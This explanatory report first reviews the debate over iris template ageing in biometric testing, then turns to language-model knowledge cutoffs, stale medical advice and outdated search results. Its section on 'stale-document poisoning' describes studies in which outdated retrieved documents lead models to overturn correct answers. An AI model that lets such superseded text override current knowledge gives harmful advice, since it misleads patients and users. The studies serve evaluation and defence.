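In *Critical examination of the IREX VI results*, Bowyer and Ortiz (2015) replied that NIST had measured something different from template ageing as the international standard for biometric testing defines it. The standard's definition covers any rise in errors over time, whether it comes from the body, how people present it or the sensor. Tabassi and colleagues counted only irreversible changes to a healthy iris or the anatomy next to it, and deliberately left out changes in pupil size. The University of Notre Dame had already pointed out in January 2014 that both sets of results could therefore be correct.

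Grother, Matey and Quinn objected in NIST's response to Bowyer and Ortiz that the broad definition of "ageing" would include even a blink, because a blink is a change over time. Readers of the headlines had understood the word to mean permanent change, as in a face. The NIST researchers added that someone could have produced Notre Dame's 153% increase within minutes by changing the room lighting.

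The two definitions are useful for different decisions. An operator staffing a desk for rejected travellers needs to know how many more rejections to expect, whatever the reason, while one deciding whether to re-enrol everyone needs to know whether the eye has permanently changed. If the lighting is at fault, re-enrolment helps only until the lighting changes again, so it would be better to fix the lamps. Researchers therefore have to define ageing before they measure it, because otherwise a correct measurement can lead to the wrong remedy.

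### What a log of successes leaves out

The second criticism concerns the border data. A NEXUS gate compares the left eye first and tries the right eye if the left fails. A traveller has up to three attempts. The gate records a distance only when an attempt succeeds, so the log contains no failures. The agency also lowered its threshold from about 0.28 to 0.27 as more people enrolled, and Tabassi and colleagues removed all distances above 0.27 to keep the threshold the same throughout.

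Statisticians call such data truncated. In this invented example, a traveller makes five attempts in each of three years. The threshold is 0.27, and ageing adds 0.04 to each distance every five years.

| Years since enrolment | Actual distances | Actual average | Distances in the log | Logged average | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 | 0.20 | all five | 0.20 | 0% |
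| 5 | 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 | 0.23 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.24, 0.26, 0.28, 0.30, 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24, 0.26 | 0.25 | 60% |

The actual average rises by 0.08, but the logged average rises by only 0.05. The rejection rate goes from zero to 60%, while the log shows no rejections in any year. A log that leaves out failures therefore can't show that a reference is stable. The problem is even harder to see if the traveller retries until one image passes, because the log then gains one good score per crossing and the number of entries stays the same.

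How much truncation affects the NEXUS estimate depends on how close the distances are to the threshold. Grother and colleagues accept that truncation lowers the estimate but argue that the effect is small. In Bowyer and Ortiz's own calculation on Notre Dame data, cutting off scores at 0.27 reduced the estimated rate of ageing by only about 15%. Correcting NIST's figure by that much would raise it from about 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 9 × 10⁻⁷ a day, within the stated uncertainty and still far below Notre Dame's 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. The 15% may not carry over exactly to a different population, but truncation would have to remove nearly all of the ageing from the estimate to account for the gap.

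NIST also argues that if ageing were making someone's iris unrecognisable to the system, their distances would rise before their last successful crossing. That holds for slow change in a frequent traveller, but it doesn't address people who stopped being recognised after a few trips, because the best estimate includes only people with at least 40 successful crossings over four years or more.

The two groups also disagree about retries. Grother and colleagues regard them as quality control, since a careless first look is not evidence about the iris if the second succeeds moments later. Ortiz and Bowyer (2015), in *Exploratory Analysis of an Operational Iris Recognition Dataset*, obtained a larger version of the log that numbered each attempt. Distances were clearly higher on successful second attempts than on successful first attempts, so the first failure was often not just a random blink.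 Ageing could explain this, but so could a poor enrolment photo, which raises every later distance for that eye.

Travellers also get better at using the cameras. Those who crossed more than once a month had an average distance of 0.129, against 0.154 for those who crossed once a year or less. Practice could therefore offset some of the effect of ageing. Grother and colleagues fitted three models to 29,654 left eyes. Distances rose by 0.004 a decade in the model that included pupil size, showed no detectable change in the one that left it out, and fell slightly in the one that allowed for practice. Any change is tiny, and the data don't show whether distances rise or fall over time.

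### Later studies

Two further studies found worse matches when more time had passed between images. Czajka, in *Template Ageing in Iris Recognition* (2013), collected images in Warsaw up to eight years apart and found statistically significant differences between short-term and long-term scores. Hofbauer, Tomeo-Reyes and Uhl, in *Isolating iris template ageing in a semi-controlled environment* (2016), tried to rule out the rival explanations. They marked the edges of each iris by hand and corrected for pupil size with a mechanical model of how the iris stretches. According to the trade publication Identity Week, images taken four years apart still matched less well than images taken within one year.

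This is the best evidence that pupil size doesn't explain everything, but it doesn't show that the iris changed. Photos from different sessions match less well than photos from the same session, even when the sessions are only weeks apart. Grother and colleagues cite a study by Tome-Gonzalez and colleagues in which this loss appeared within a month and then stopped growing. They also note that Czajka's scores worsened more over the first two years than over the following seven. Ageing should continue with time, so a study needs to compare photos across several long gaps and control the lighting throughout to distinguish ageing from a one-off difference between sessions.

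The border log is too uneven to serve as that study. Ortiz and Bowyer later found that its distances vary with season and location, and Identity Week's *Iris aging pitfalls in studying big data from operational scenarios* (2016) reports their view that attributing a trend to any single cause would be speculative. Rapid, permanent change in most adult irises is still very unlikely, because it would make the millions of successful NEXUS matches years after enrolment hard to explain. The NEXUS data don't show how many travellers the gates turned away, or whether that number grew.

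## Where a language model's knowledge stops

The facts stored in a language model come from texts of many dates. Developers usually publish a declared cutoff, the date at which the training data end. The effective cutoff, the date up to which the model's answers are current, is often earlier and varies by subject. Users often assume the two are the same. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who asks for tax advice from a model with a declared cutoff of 2023, although its knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022.

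Lazaridou and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models get worse at predicting new text as time passes after their training data end, and Luu and colleagues found in 2022 that accuracy on many language tasks also falls. Cheng and colleagues looked for the date that best matches what a particular model has learned from a given source.

### Dating a model by its fit to old pages

Researchers can use a language model's next-word probabilities to measure how well it predicts a page that already exists. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

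perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Text that closely resembles the training data tends to have a low perplexity. If the 2019 version of a page has a lower perplexity than the 2017 and 2022 versions, the training data probably contained mostly the 2019 version or something close to it.

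Cheng and colleagues downloaded monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They calculated a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of values in each month, and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Some perplexity curves have a broad dip instead of a sharp low point, so the researchers advise reading the result as a range of dates.

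For models trained on the Pile, an open collection of texts, perplexity was lowest for Wikipedia versions from March 2020, as expected, because the Pile contains three copies of Wikipedia from that month. RedPajama, a later open model, was trained on a complete copy of Wikipedia from 2023, but its perplexity was lowest for versions from mid-2019. Falcon-RW's developers excluded all pages on Wikipedia's own site from the training data, but the model's perplexity still had a low point around January 2020 because other websites republish Wikipedia's text.

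### Why old pages outnumber new ones

To explain the early dates, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of open training data for copies of the same Wikipedia pages and matched each copy to the monthly version it most resembled. In RedPajama's data, more than 80% of the copies matched versions from before 2023.

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly publishes copies of a large part of the web, known as dumps. A dump contains what was online when the crawler visited, and much of that was already old. Cheng and colleagues found that a dump from 2023 contains versions of Wikipedia pages going back to 2016. A developer who adds a new dump to make a model more current therefore also adds a lot of old text.

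Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, should limit the damage, but it often misses near-copies. The researchers found pairs of documents that had both survived deduplication even though they differed only in spacing or citation numbers. Many copies of an old version may therefore remain in the data, while the official recent copy appears once.

Successful deduplication can also make a model's knowledge older. Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, includes a second set trained on a deduplicated Pile, which lacked the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia. In that set, the sharp low point disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. The effective cutoff therefore depends on the number of copies of each version as well as the date of the newest one, and a developer can move it later by repeating current pages.

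Outsiders can check such explanations only when the training data are public. In *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), from the research institute Ai2, Marc Marone, one of the researchers, says the team also applied the method to some closed models but could not verify the results as it could for Ai2's open model, OLMo.

Perplexity is an indirect measure of what a model knows. Most of a page's text stays the same from year to year, so a model could fit the 2019 wording best and still answer correctly about an event in 2022. A newer method, from *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), uses verb tense instead. It gives a model openings such as "In 1960 there" and compares the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The model's implied present is the first year for which the past tense is the less likely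 choice.

In tests on 13 base models, which developers have pretrained but not yet turned into chatbots, the year implied by verb tense differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data end in December 2023, verb tense pointed to 2022 and perplexity to May 2019.

The comparison is a little unfair to the older method. The Wikipedia versions it uses stop in April 2023, so it could not have given the right date for the five models whose training data end in December 2023. Cheng and colleagues were also looking for the version of a source that a model fits best, which need not date from the end of the model's training data. For example, Llama 3.1 8B can have training data from December 2023 and still fit the 2019 version of Wikipedia best.

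### Why the last months are thinly covered

Even with perfectly fresh crawls, training data would cover recent months more thinly than earlier ones, because people go on writing about an event long after it happens. Suppose websites publish 400 pages about an election in the first month and 100 pages a month for the next 20 months. Training data that end one month after the election contain at most 400 pages about it. Data that end 21 months after it can contain up to 2,400, which gives the model six times as much text from which to learn the result.

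Models are most likely to get facts that change wrong, because the training data also contain the old value. If a prime minister took office a month before the cutoff, the data include only a month of news about the new leader in office, but several years of it about the predecessor. The model may name the predecessor even though its training data contain the right answer.

Anthropic publishes two dates for its Claude models, the end of the training data and a "reliable knowledge cutoff". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* describes the second as the date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, that date is February 2025. Its training data run to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, so users should expect patchy knowledge of the five months in between.

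### Finding the boundary with dated questions

A more direct test is to ask a model about events week by week and see where its answers fail. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to extract some 8,400 candidate questions. They reviewed these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven a week, that nobody could reliably have answered before the event. One of these was who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 because the holiday always falls on 5 May.

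Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, these scores agreed well with those of two human raters (Cohen's kappa was 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

The researchers put the scores in date order and used an algorithm called PELT to find the points at which the average changes. PELT divides the series into segments so as to minimise

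total cost = sum of the costs of all segments + β × number of breaks

A segment's cost is usually the sum of the squared differences between its scores and their average. The penalty β (beta) stops the algorithm from adding a break for every small fluctuation. Take ten scores in date order: 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. As a single segment, they have an average of 1 and a cost of 8. With a break in the middle, the averages are 1.8 and 0.2 and the total cost is 1.6, so the algorithm adds the break if β is below 6.4.

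The table compares the dates of these breaks with the developer's declared cutoff and with the date the model itself gave when asked.

| Model | Declared cutoff | Model's own answer | Breaks in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
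| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

The last break is within about a month of the declared cutoff for GPT-4o, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but ten months before it for gpt-oss-120b. The average score of gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.72 to 0.19 on later events, but it declined to answer only 32% of the questions about them, so most of its responses to those questions were wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, declined 95% of the questions about events after December 2024.

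Pęzik and colleagues suggest that an early break, such as Claude Sonnet 4's in February 2023, may mark the end of a first round of pretraining, which the developer later supplemented with a smaller amount of newer text. Their own results make it doubtful that the break reflects a developer's own schedule. Eleven of the 35 models they tested, from nine companies, have their first break between 19 and 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a phase of training in the same week. The companies may have used the same web data, since RefinedWeb, a widely used public collection, ends that month. The questions may also get harder from that point, although Grok 4's scores do not drop there.

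Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 at an early break in February 2023, while the share of questions it declined rose from 28.7% to 46.8%. If a declined question scores zero, the questions it did answer averaged about 1.75 both before and after the break, so a user would see more unanswered questions about the later period but answers of about the same quality.

The boundary also depends on model size. Meta declares the same cutoff for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, but the 8B model's only break is in March 2023, six months before the 70B model's last break. Google's Gemma 3 4B has its break four months before the 27B model's last one. Smaller models store fewer facts, and they probably lose recent facts with little coverage first. In Cheng and colleagues' test, however, models of very different sizes had their lowest perplexity at the same date. The training data largely determine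 which version of a page a model fits best, but the model's capacity also affects which facts it can recall.

### Models' own statements about their cutoff

Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. In Pęzik and colleagues' tests, Grok 4 gave a date about a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b gave one two years before the break in its scores. A language model has no record of its own training, so it produces a likely answer, and its training data contain many statements about older models. gpt-oss-120b and several other models in the study gave September 2021, the declared cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had probably learned from text about that model.

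Developers can also teach a model what to answer when asked for the current year. When van Adrichem and colleagues asked two sizes of OLMo 2 for the year in ten different ways, the base models gave inconsistent answers that averaged between 2011 and 2016. After fine-tuning on example conversations, both models answered 2023 every time. The date a model gives therefore depends heavily on fine-tuning, and it can be wrong even when the model has good knowledge of recent events. Some chatbots have denied recent events for this reason.

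Fine-tuning also complicates the benchmark. Developers may train a model to decline questions about anything after its declared cutoff, and such a model would fail questions even when it had learned the answers. Pęzik and colleagues therefore report how often each model declined, but a refusal alone doesn't show whether the model didn't know the answer.

### Superseded medical guidance

News questions test whether a model has learned of a new event, but a model can also give advice that is no longer right. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model relied on older, less protective American thresholds and did not indicate that its information might be out of date. The European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, after the model's declared cutoff.

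Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, measured how common such answers are. They collected medical guidelines that the same organisation had issued on the same topic in different years, and used language models to find recommendations that had changed. This gave them a set of 721 multiple-choice questions called TempoMed-Bench. Each question offers the current recommendation, the superseded one, two plausible but wrong alternatives and "I don't know". The researchers put each question to the models three times with the options in different orders.

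| Model | Current | Superseded | Other wrong option | "I don't know" | Unusable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

When GPT-5 chose a wrong recommendation, it chose the superseded one 84% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong recommendations would have selected it a third of the time, so most of these errors are stale recall. For Llama 3.1 8B the share was 64%, so more of its errors may be confabulation. GPT-4o gave superseded advice half as often as GPT-5, mainly because it answered "I don't know" to more than a third of the questions.

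These figures may not carry over to ordinary use. The questions name the year of the guideline, which patients would rarely do, and that hint could make the current answer easier to find. Some answer keys may be wrong, because language models found the changes and other language models checked them. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models have later cutoffs.

Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the year of the current guideline, with no sharp drop at the models' declared cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in training data because doctors and researchers have had less time to cite it. Recent news is thinly covered for the same reason. LLMLagBench scores do fall sharply, probably because its questions are different. Nobody can predict a news event such as a shooting outside a hotel, but a new guideline often adopts treatments that earlier trials have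 already supported. A model that learned about those trials could choose the right option without having seen the guideline. There are also few guideline questions for each year, so random variation could hide a modest drop at the cutoff.

When Guan and colleagues asked models what an older guideline had recommended, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidance. A doctor who reviews an old treatment decision needs to know what was standard at the time, so a model that knows only the latest advice can also mislead.

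In another experiment, the researchers took topics with exactly two guideline versions and asked, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether each version's recommendation was valid. The answers should switch once, in the year of the update. GPT-5's answers did so in about 4% of cases and followed no coherent pattern in 78%. The test is strict because each case requires 54 answers. A model that got each one right 98% of the time, independently, would get all 54 right in only about a third of cases, but GPT-5 scored far below that.

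Search tools did not consistently improve accuracy. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to two agentic systems, ToolUniverse and Biomni, in which the model decides what to look up and when. ToolUniverse raised GPT-5's accuracy from 79.7% to 85.3% on current guidance and from 37.7% to 51.9% on past guidance. The starting figure is higher than in the main test, so only the differences are informative. With Biomni, GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance fell by about three points. GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by less than four points. In one failure that the researchers examined, the search found the right guideline but also pages that contradicted it.

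### Declared cutoffs and release dates in 2026

A model's knowledge is some months old at release, because developers need time to train and test the model after they stop collecting data. The lag can now be as short as two months.

| Model | Declared cutoff | Release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 2 months |
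| Gemini 3.7 Flash | March 2026 | August 2026 | 4–5 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2–3 months |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | 3–4 months |

The lags are measured from the end of the cutoff month. The dates for the first two models come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Opus 5*, and the dates for the last two come from its *Models overview* and model reports (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff, and Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* covered its release.

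The table gives a single cutoff date for Gemini 3.7 Flash, March 2026, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) warns that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. That is 14 months before the declared cutoff and about a year and a half before release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the card for the model it is based on, also gives March 2026 but includes no such warning. The older model probably has the same gap, since Google DeepMind links the January 2025 limit to the whole Gemini 3 family.

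For each of Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives the same month for the reliable cutoff and the end of the training data. Coverage of the final weeks of that data is likely to be thinner than the matching dates suggest, because people had written little about those weeks when data collection ended. Questions about dated events, like those in LLMLagBench, could settle this.

The lag in a model's stored knowledge is smallest at release and grows for as long as the model is in use. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027, and by then even its newest facts will be 14 months old.

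## When retrieved documents are out of date

Search makes up for a language model's old knowledge only if the model decides to search and the pages it finds are current. An outdated page can cause the model to give a wrong answer when it would have been right without the page.

### Why search returns outdated pages

Many retrieval programs represent the question and each passage as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and look for the closest matches. Murshed found that this kind of similarity search often ranks an outdated version of a fact first.

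Keyword search also returns outdated pages alongside current ones. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) loaded a keyword search engine with current and past versions of Wikipedia articles and searched it using questions whose answers had changed. The top five results included a page with the current answer for 87% of the questions and an outdated page for 88%.

Sometimes the newer document is harder to find because it uses different words from the question. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives an example in which an engineer asks whether a security flaw in the software library lodash is still unpatched. The original warning matches the question almost word for word. The note announcing the fix, published two months later, describes a new release and ranked 420th among 2,300 documents.

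Bacellar then tested three real collections, checking whether the top five results included the document now in force. Embedding search did so for 27% of queries about security advisories, 17% about overruled US Supreme Court decisions and 6% about drug records. A two-stage search, which finds a relevant document and then looks up later documents about the same product, drug or legal question, raised these figures to 98%, 93% and 77%. With ordinary search results, GPT-4o-mini wrongly told users that no patch existed in 39% of the cases where one did. The two-stage search reduced this to 16%.

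Web search also adds a delay, because AI services often answer from stored copies of pages. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, asked several services about a test page, changed the page and asked again. OpenAI's service began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more. The answers did not show how old the copy was. A day's delay can make an answer about a share price wrong, but it hardly matters for a rule that changed last year.

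### Stale-document poisoning

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested what happens when an outdated document reaches the model. They collected 317 "knowledge reversals" from official sources that carry dates: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Each has a question, a current answer and a superseded answer that was once correct. One example is the advice, since withdrawn or narrowed, to routinely give beta-blockers after a heart attack to patients whose hearts still pump normally. The researchers also wrote a short document supporting each answer.

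They first put each question to the model without a document and set aside the questions it got wrong. They then repeated the remaining questions with the outdated document:

poisoning rate = right answers that the outdated document made wrong / all answers that were right without it

The poisoning rate separates harm done by the document from gaps in the model's knowledge. If a model answers 50 questions correctly on its own but gets 15 of them wrong when given an outdated document, its poisoning rate is 30%, regardless of how many other questions it got wrong without the document. Two models' rates may therefore be based on different sets of questions.

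The main comparison of prompts used medical questions and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The neutral prompt included the document and its year, with no instruction. With this prompt, 30% of Llama's 53 right answers and 37% of Qwen's 51 became wrong. When the researchers told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they already knew, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

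The higher rates partly measure instruction-following, since a model that follows an outdated document under this instruction is doing what the developer asked. The neutral prompt better shows how easily outdated text alone overrides a model's stored knowledge. But developers do tell chatbots to rely on supplied documents, so the higher rates are relevant in practice.

With the instruction in place, poisoning varied widely between subjects:

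| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |

Larger models were not consistently better at resisting outdated documents, and in medicine both larger models did worse than smaller models from the same families. Better knowledge did not reliably protect a model either. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, answered at least 92% of the questions in every subject correctly without a document. Outdated documents still overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, compared with 12 of 46 in law, two of 18 in software and two of 15 in platform policy. The prompt for this test probably included the study's standard instruction to follow the document.

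Ahmed and colleagues also gave six models the current medical documents, again with the instruction. With these documents, the models corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong on their own and changed none of their right answers to wrong ones. Because the models can clearly use a document, the researchers describe the problem as one of selective trust. The comparison with the outdated documents is a little uneven, because those had to overturn right answers, while the current documents had to correct wrong ones.

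The documents were also simpler than real pages. Each consisted of a year and a brief recommendation. A real page might include a notice that newer guidance has replaced it, and a search usually returns several pages.

Scoring free-text answers added some error. The researchers used a language model as the judge and checked it against human labels for 200 answers. The two PhD students who labelled these initially agreed on only 76% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.62), and a third person settled the 48 disagreements. The judge matched the final labels for 92.5% of the answers overall, but for only 84% of those on platform policy. Errors this large could account for small differences between models, but are unlikely to explain a rise from 30% to 66%.

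Ouyang and colleagues had already found a similar weakness using Wikipedia passages. In one condition, each model received a passage with the current answer and two passages similar to the question that didn't answer it. In another, an outdated passage replaced one of the two unhelpful ones.

| Model | Right answers, no outdated passage | Right answers, one outdated passage | Incorrect or misleading answers, no outdated passage | Incorrect or misleading answers, one outdated passage |
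|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 67% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

Extra text alone can't explain these losses, because both conditions used three passages. The models did worse even though the prompt included today's date, each passage's date and an instruction to prefer the most current information.

A model sometimes used a passage it had correctly identified as outdated. When Llama 3.1 70B identified the outdated passage but failed to identify the current one as current, it gave an incorrect or misleading answer 36% of the time, compared with 4% when it judged both passages correctly.

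### Changing only the date of the question

An outdated document differs from a current one both in its advice and in whether that advice still applies. To separate these two differences, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals of advice for which official sources show when the old advice stopped applying. They changed only the date for which the model had to answer, keeping the document, the question and the two answer options the same. The old answer was right for the earlier date and wrong for the later one, so a model that takes validity into account should switch answers.

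One version of the test gave only the dates, another added a sentence stating when the document stopped applying, and the third put the same information in a small table.

The researchers cite the overruling of *Chevron* as a typical legal reversal, and it can illustrate all three. In 1984, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Chevron* that judges should accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. It overruled that decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on 28 June 2024. Suppose a document from 2015 explains the *Chevron* doctrine, and the question is whether a court must defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The right answer is yes for March 2023 and no for March 2025.

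In the first form, the prompt gives only the dates of the document (2015) and the question (2023 or 2025). It doesn't include the change in the law, so the model must already have learned about *Loper Bright*. The second form adds that the doctrine stopped applying on 28 June 2024, so the model only has to check whether the question's date is earlier or later. In the third, the model makes the same comparison using a date in a table.

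The score is the share of old answers while the document was valid minus the share after it had lapsed. A score of 1 means the model switched every time, and 0 means the change of date made no overall difference.

| Model | Dates alone | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
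| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Given a stated end date, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases with both the sentence and the table. Llama 3.1 70B switched correctly in 47 cases with the sentence and all 50 with the table. With dates alone, the two models switched correctly in six and seven cases.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the models had temporal information but didn't use it reliably. But the dates-only test also depends on what a model knows. Llama 3.1's training data end in December 2023, so it could not have learned about *Loper Bright*, and it could not have inferred the change from the dates 2015 and 2025. A fairer test of reasoning would include only reversals that the model is known to have learned. Either way, large models can apply an end date when they have one, and a publication date is a poor substitute.

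### A ranking that favours newer documents

Most documents carry no end date, so a retrieval program may have only the publication date to go on. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results before the model sees them. It works as follows:

1. An embedding search finds the four documents most similar to the question.
2. The program gives each one a recency value between 0 and 1, where 0 is the year of the oldest document in the index and 1 the year of the newest.
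3. It checks the text for explicit wording about one rule superseding another.
4. It combines the three results into a score and ranks the documents by it.

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text has such wording

Suppose the index covers 2004 to 2024, and a current document from 2024 has a similarity of 0.80 while an outdated one from 2014 has 0.84. Similarity alone would rank the outdated document first. Their recency values are 1 and 0.5, so without any bonus the current document scores 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90 and the outdated one 0.42 + 0.25 = 0.67. If someone had swapped the two dates by mistake, the scores would be 0.65 and 0.92, and the outdated document would rank first. Competing versions of a document often differ by only a few hundredths in similarity, while recency can add half a point, so the formula almost always ranks the newest first.

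With correct dates, the re-ranker lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine. Three of the four reductions were statistically significant. For GPT-4o in law, the rate fell from 70% to 61%. When dates were missing, results ranged from a drop in poisoning of four points to a rise of about one. When the dates were wrong, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any subject, which was worse than ranking by similarity alone.

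Even with correct dates, the rate stayed above 50% in all four comparisons. These figures match percentages of all 100 legal and all 87 medical questions, so they seem to include questions the models would have got wrong without any document, which means they are not directly comparable with the earlier poisoning rates.

### When the newest document is the wrong one

Preferring newer documents makes sense for many questions, because users usually want to know what applies now and the latest official version of a rule normally replaces the one before it. In Ouyang and colleagues' search engine, marking down older pages reduced the share of questions with an outdated page in the top five from 88% to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current page from 87% to 70%. Ranking by date pushes down pages that are still correct but haven't been edited for years, along with the outdated ones.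 Karhade's search had failed for the same reason when it marked down all facts by age at a single rate.

A new page can also repeat an old claim. *NuggetIndex* (2026) points out that a document published in 2023 may describe events from 2020, while one from 2018 may contain a fact that stayed true until 2022. In a ranking by date, a 2026 blog post that repeats withdrawn medical advice would outrank the 2024 guideline that withdrew it. Correcting a typo can also make a page look newer than it is by resetting its "last updated" date.

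Language models that rank search results can be swayed by publication dates. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages, then added invented publication dates and had them rank the passages again. The lowest-ranked passage was dated 2025, and each one above it was a year older, back to 1926. Every model moved "newer" passages up. One passage moved 95 places, but the average shift was about two to five. In a second test, four of the models chose between pairs of equally relevant passages. The researchers then put an old date on the preferred passage and a new date on the other, which reversed up to 25% of a model's choices on average.

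This is compatible with Ahmed and colleagues' finding that dates alone had little effect, because the tasks differ. A model that ranks several passages can use dates to choose between them, but a model with a single document can't tell from the document's date whether its advice still applies.

Some questions require an old rule even when a newer one exists. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes a German motorist whom police suspected of drunk driving on 3 March 2017. An officer ordered a blood test without asking a judge, although one was available, which was unlawful at the time. Since 24 August 2017, the police have been able to order such tests themselves, so a model that applies the latest version of the law wrongly concludes that the order was lawful.

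### Searching by period of validity

Prior and colleagues built a retrieval system that looks for the law in force on the date of the events in a question. It extracts that date, removes every version of a statute that was not valid then, and searches the rest. They tested it on 312 questions that legal experts had checked. Some questions depended on amendments made after the models' training, and others on versions that Parliament had since replaced. The table gives the share of answers with a fully correct legal outcome, excluding questions that required several provisions.

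| Model and type of question | No documents | Web search | Search filtered by validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, recent amendment | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, recent amendment | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| ChatGPT-5.2, older version applies | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older version applies | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |

The ranges cover two ways of selecting provisions after the filter. Many questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can guess the right outcome. Without documents, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome for 40% of the questions but never earned full marks for its legal reasoning.

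On questions that required older law, web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for cases from late October 2014 onwards than for earlier ones. Prior and colleagues attribute this to search engines favouring new pages. Old versions of statutes may also be harder to find because Germany has no official, public, machine-readable database of them.

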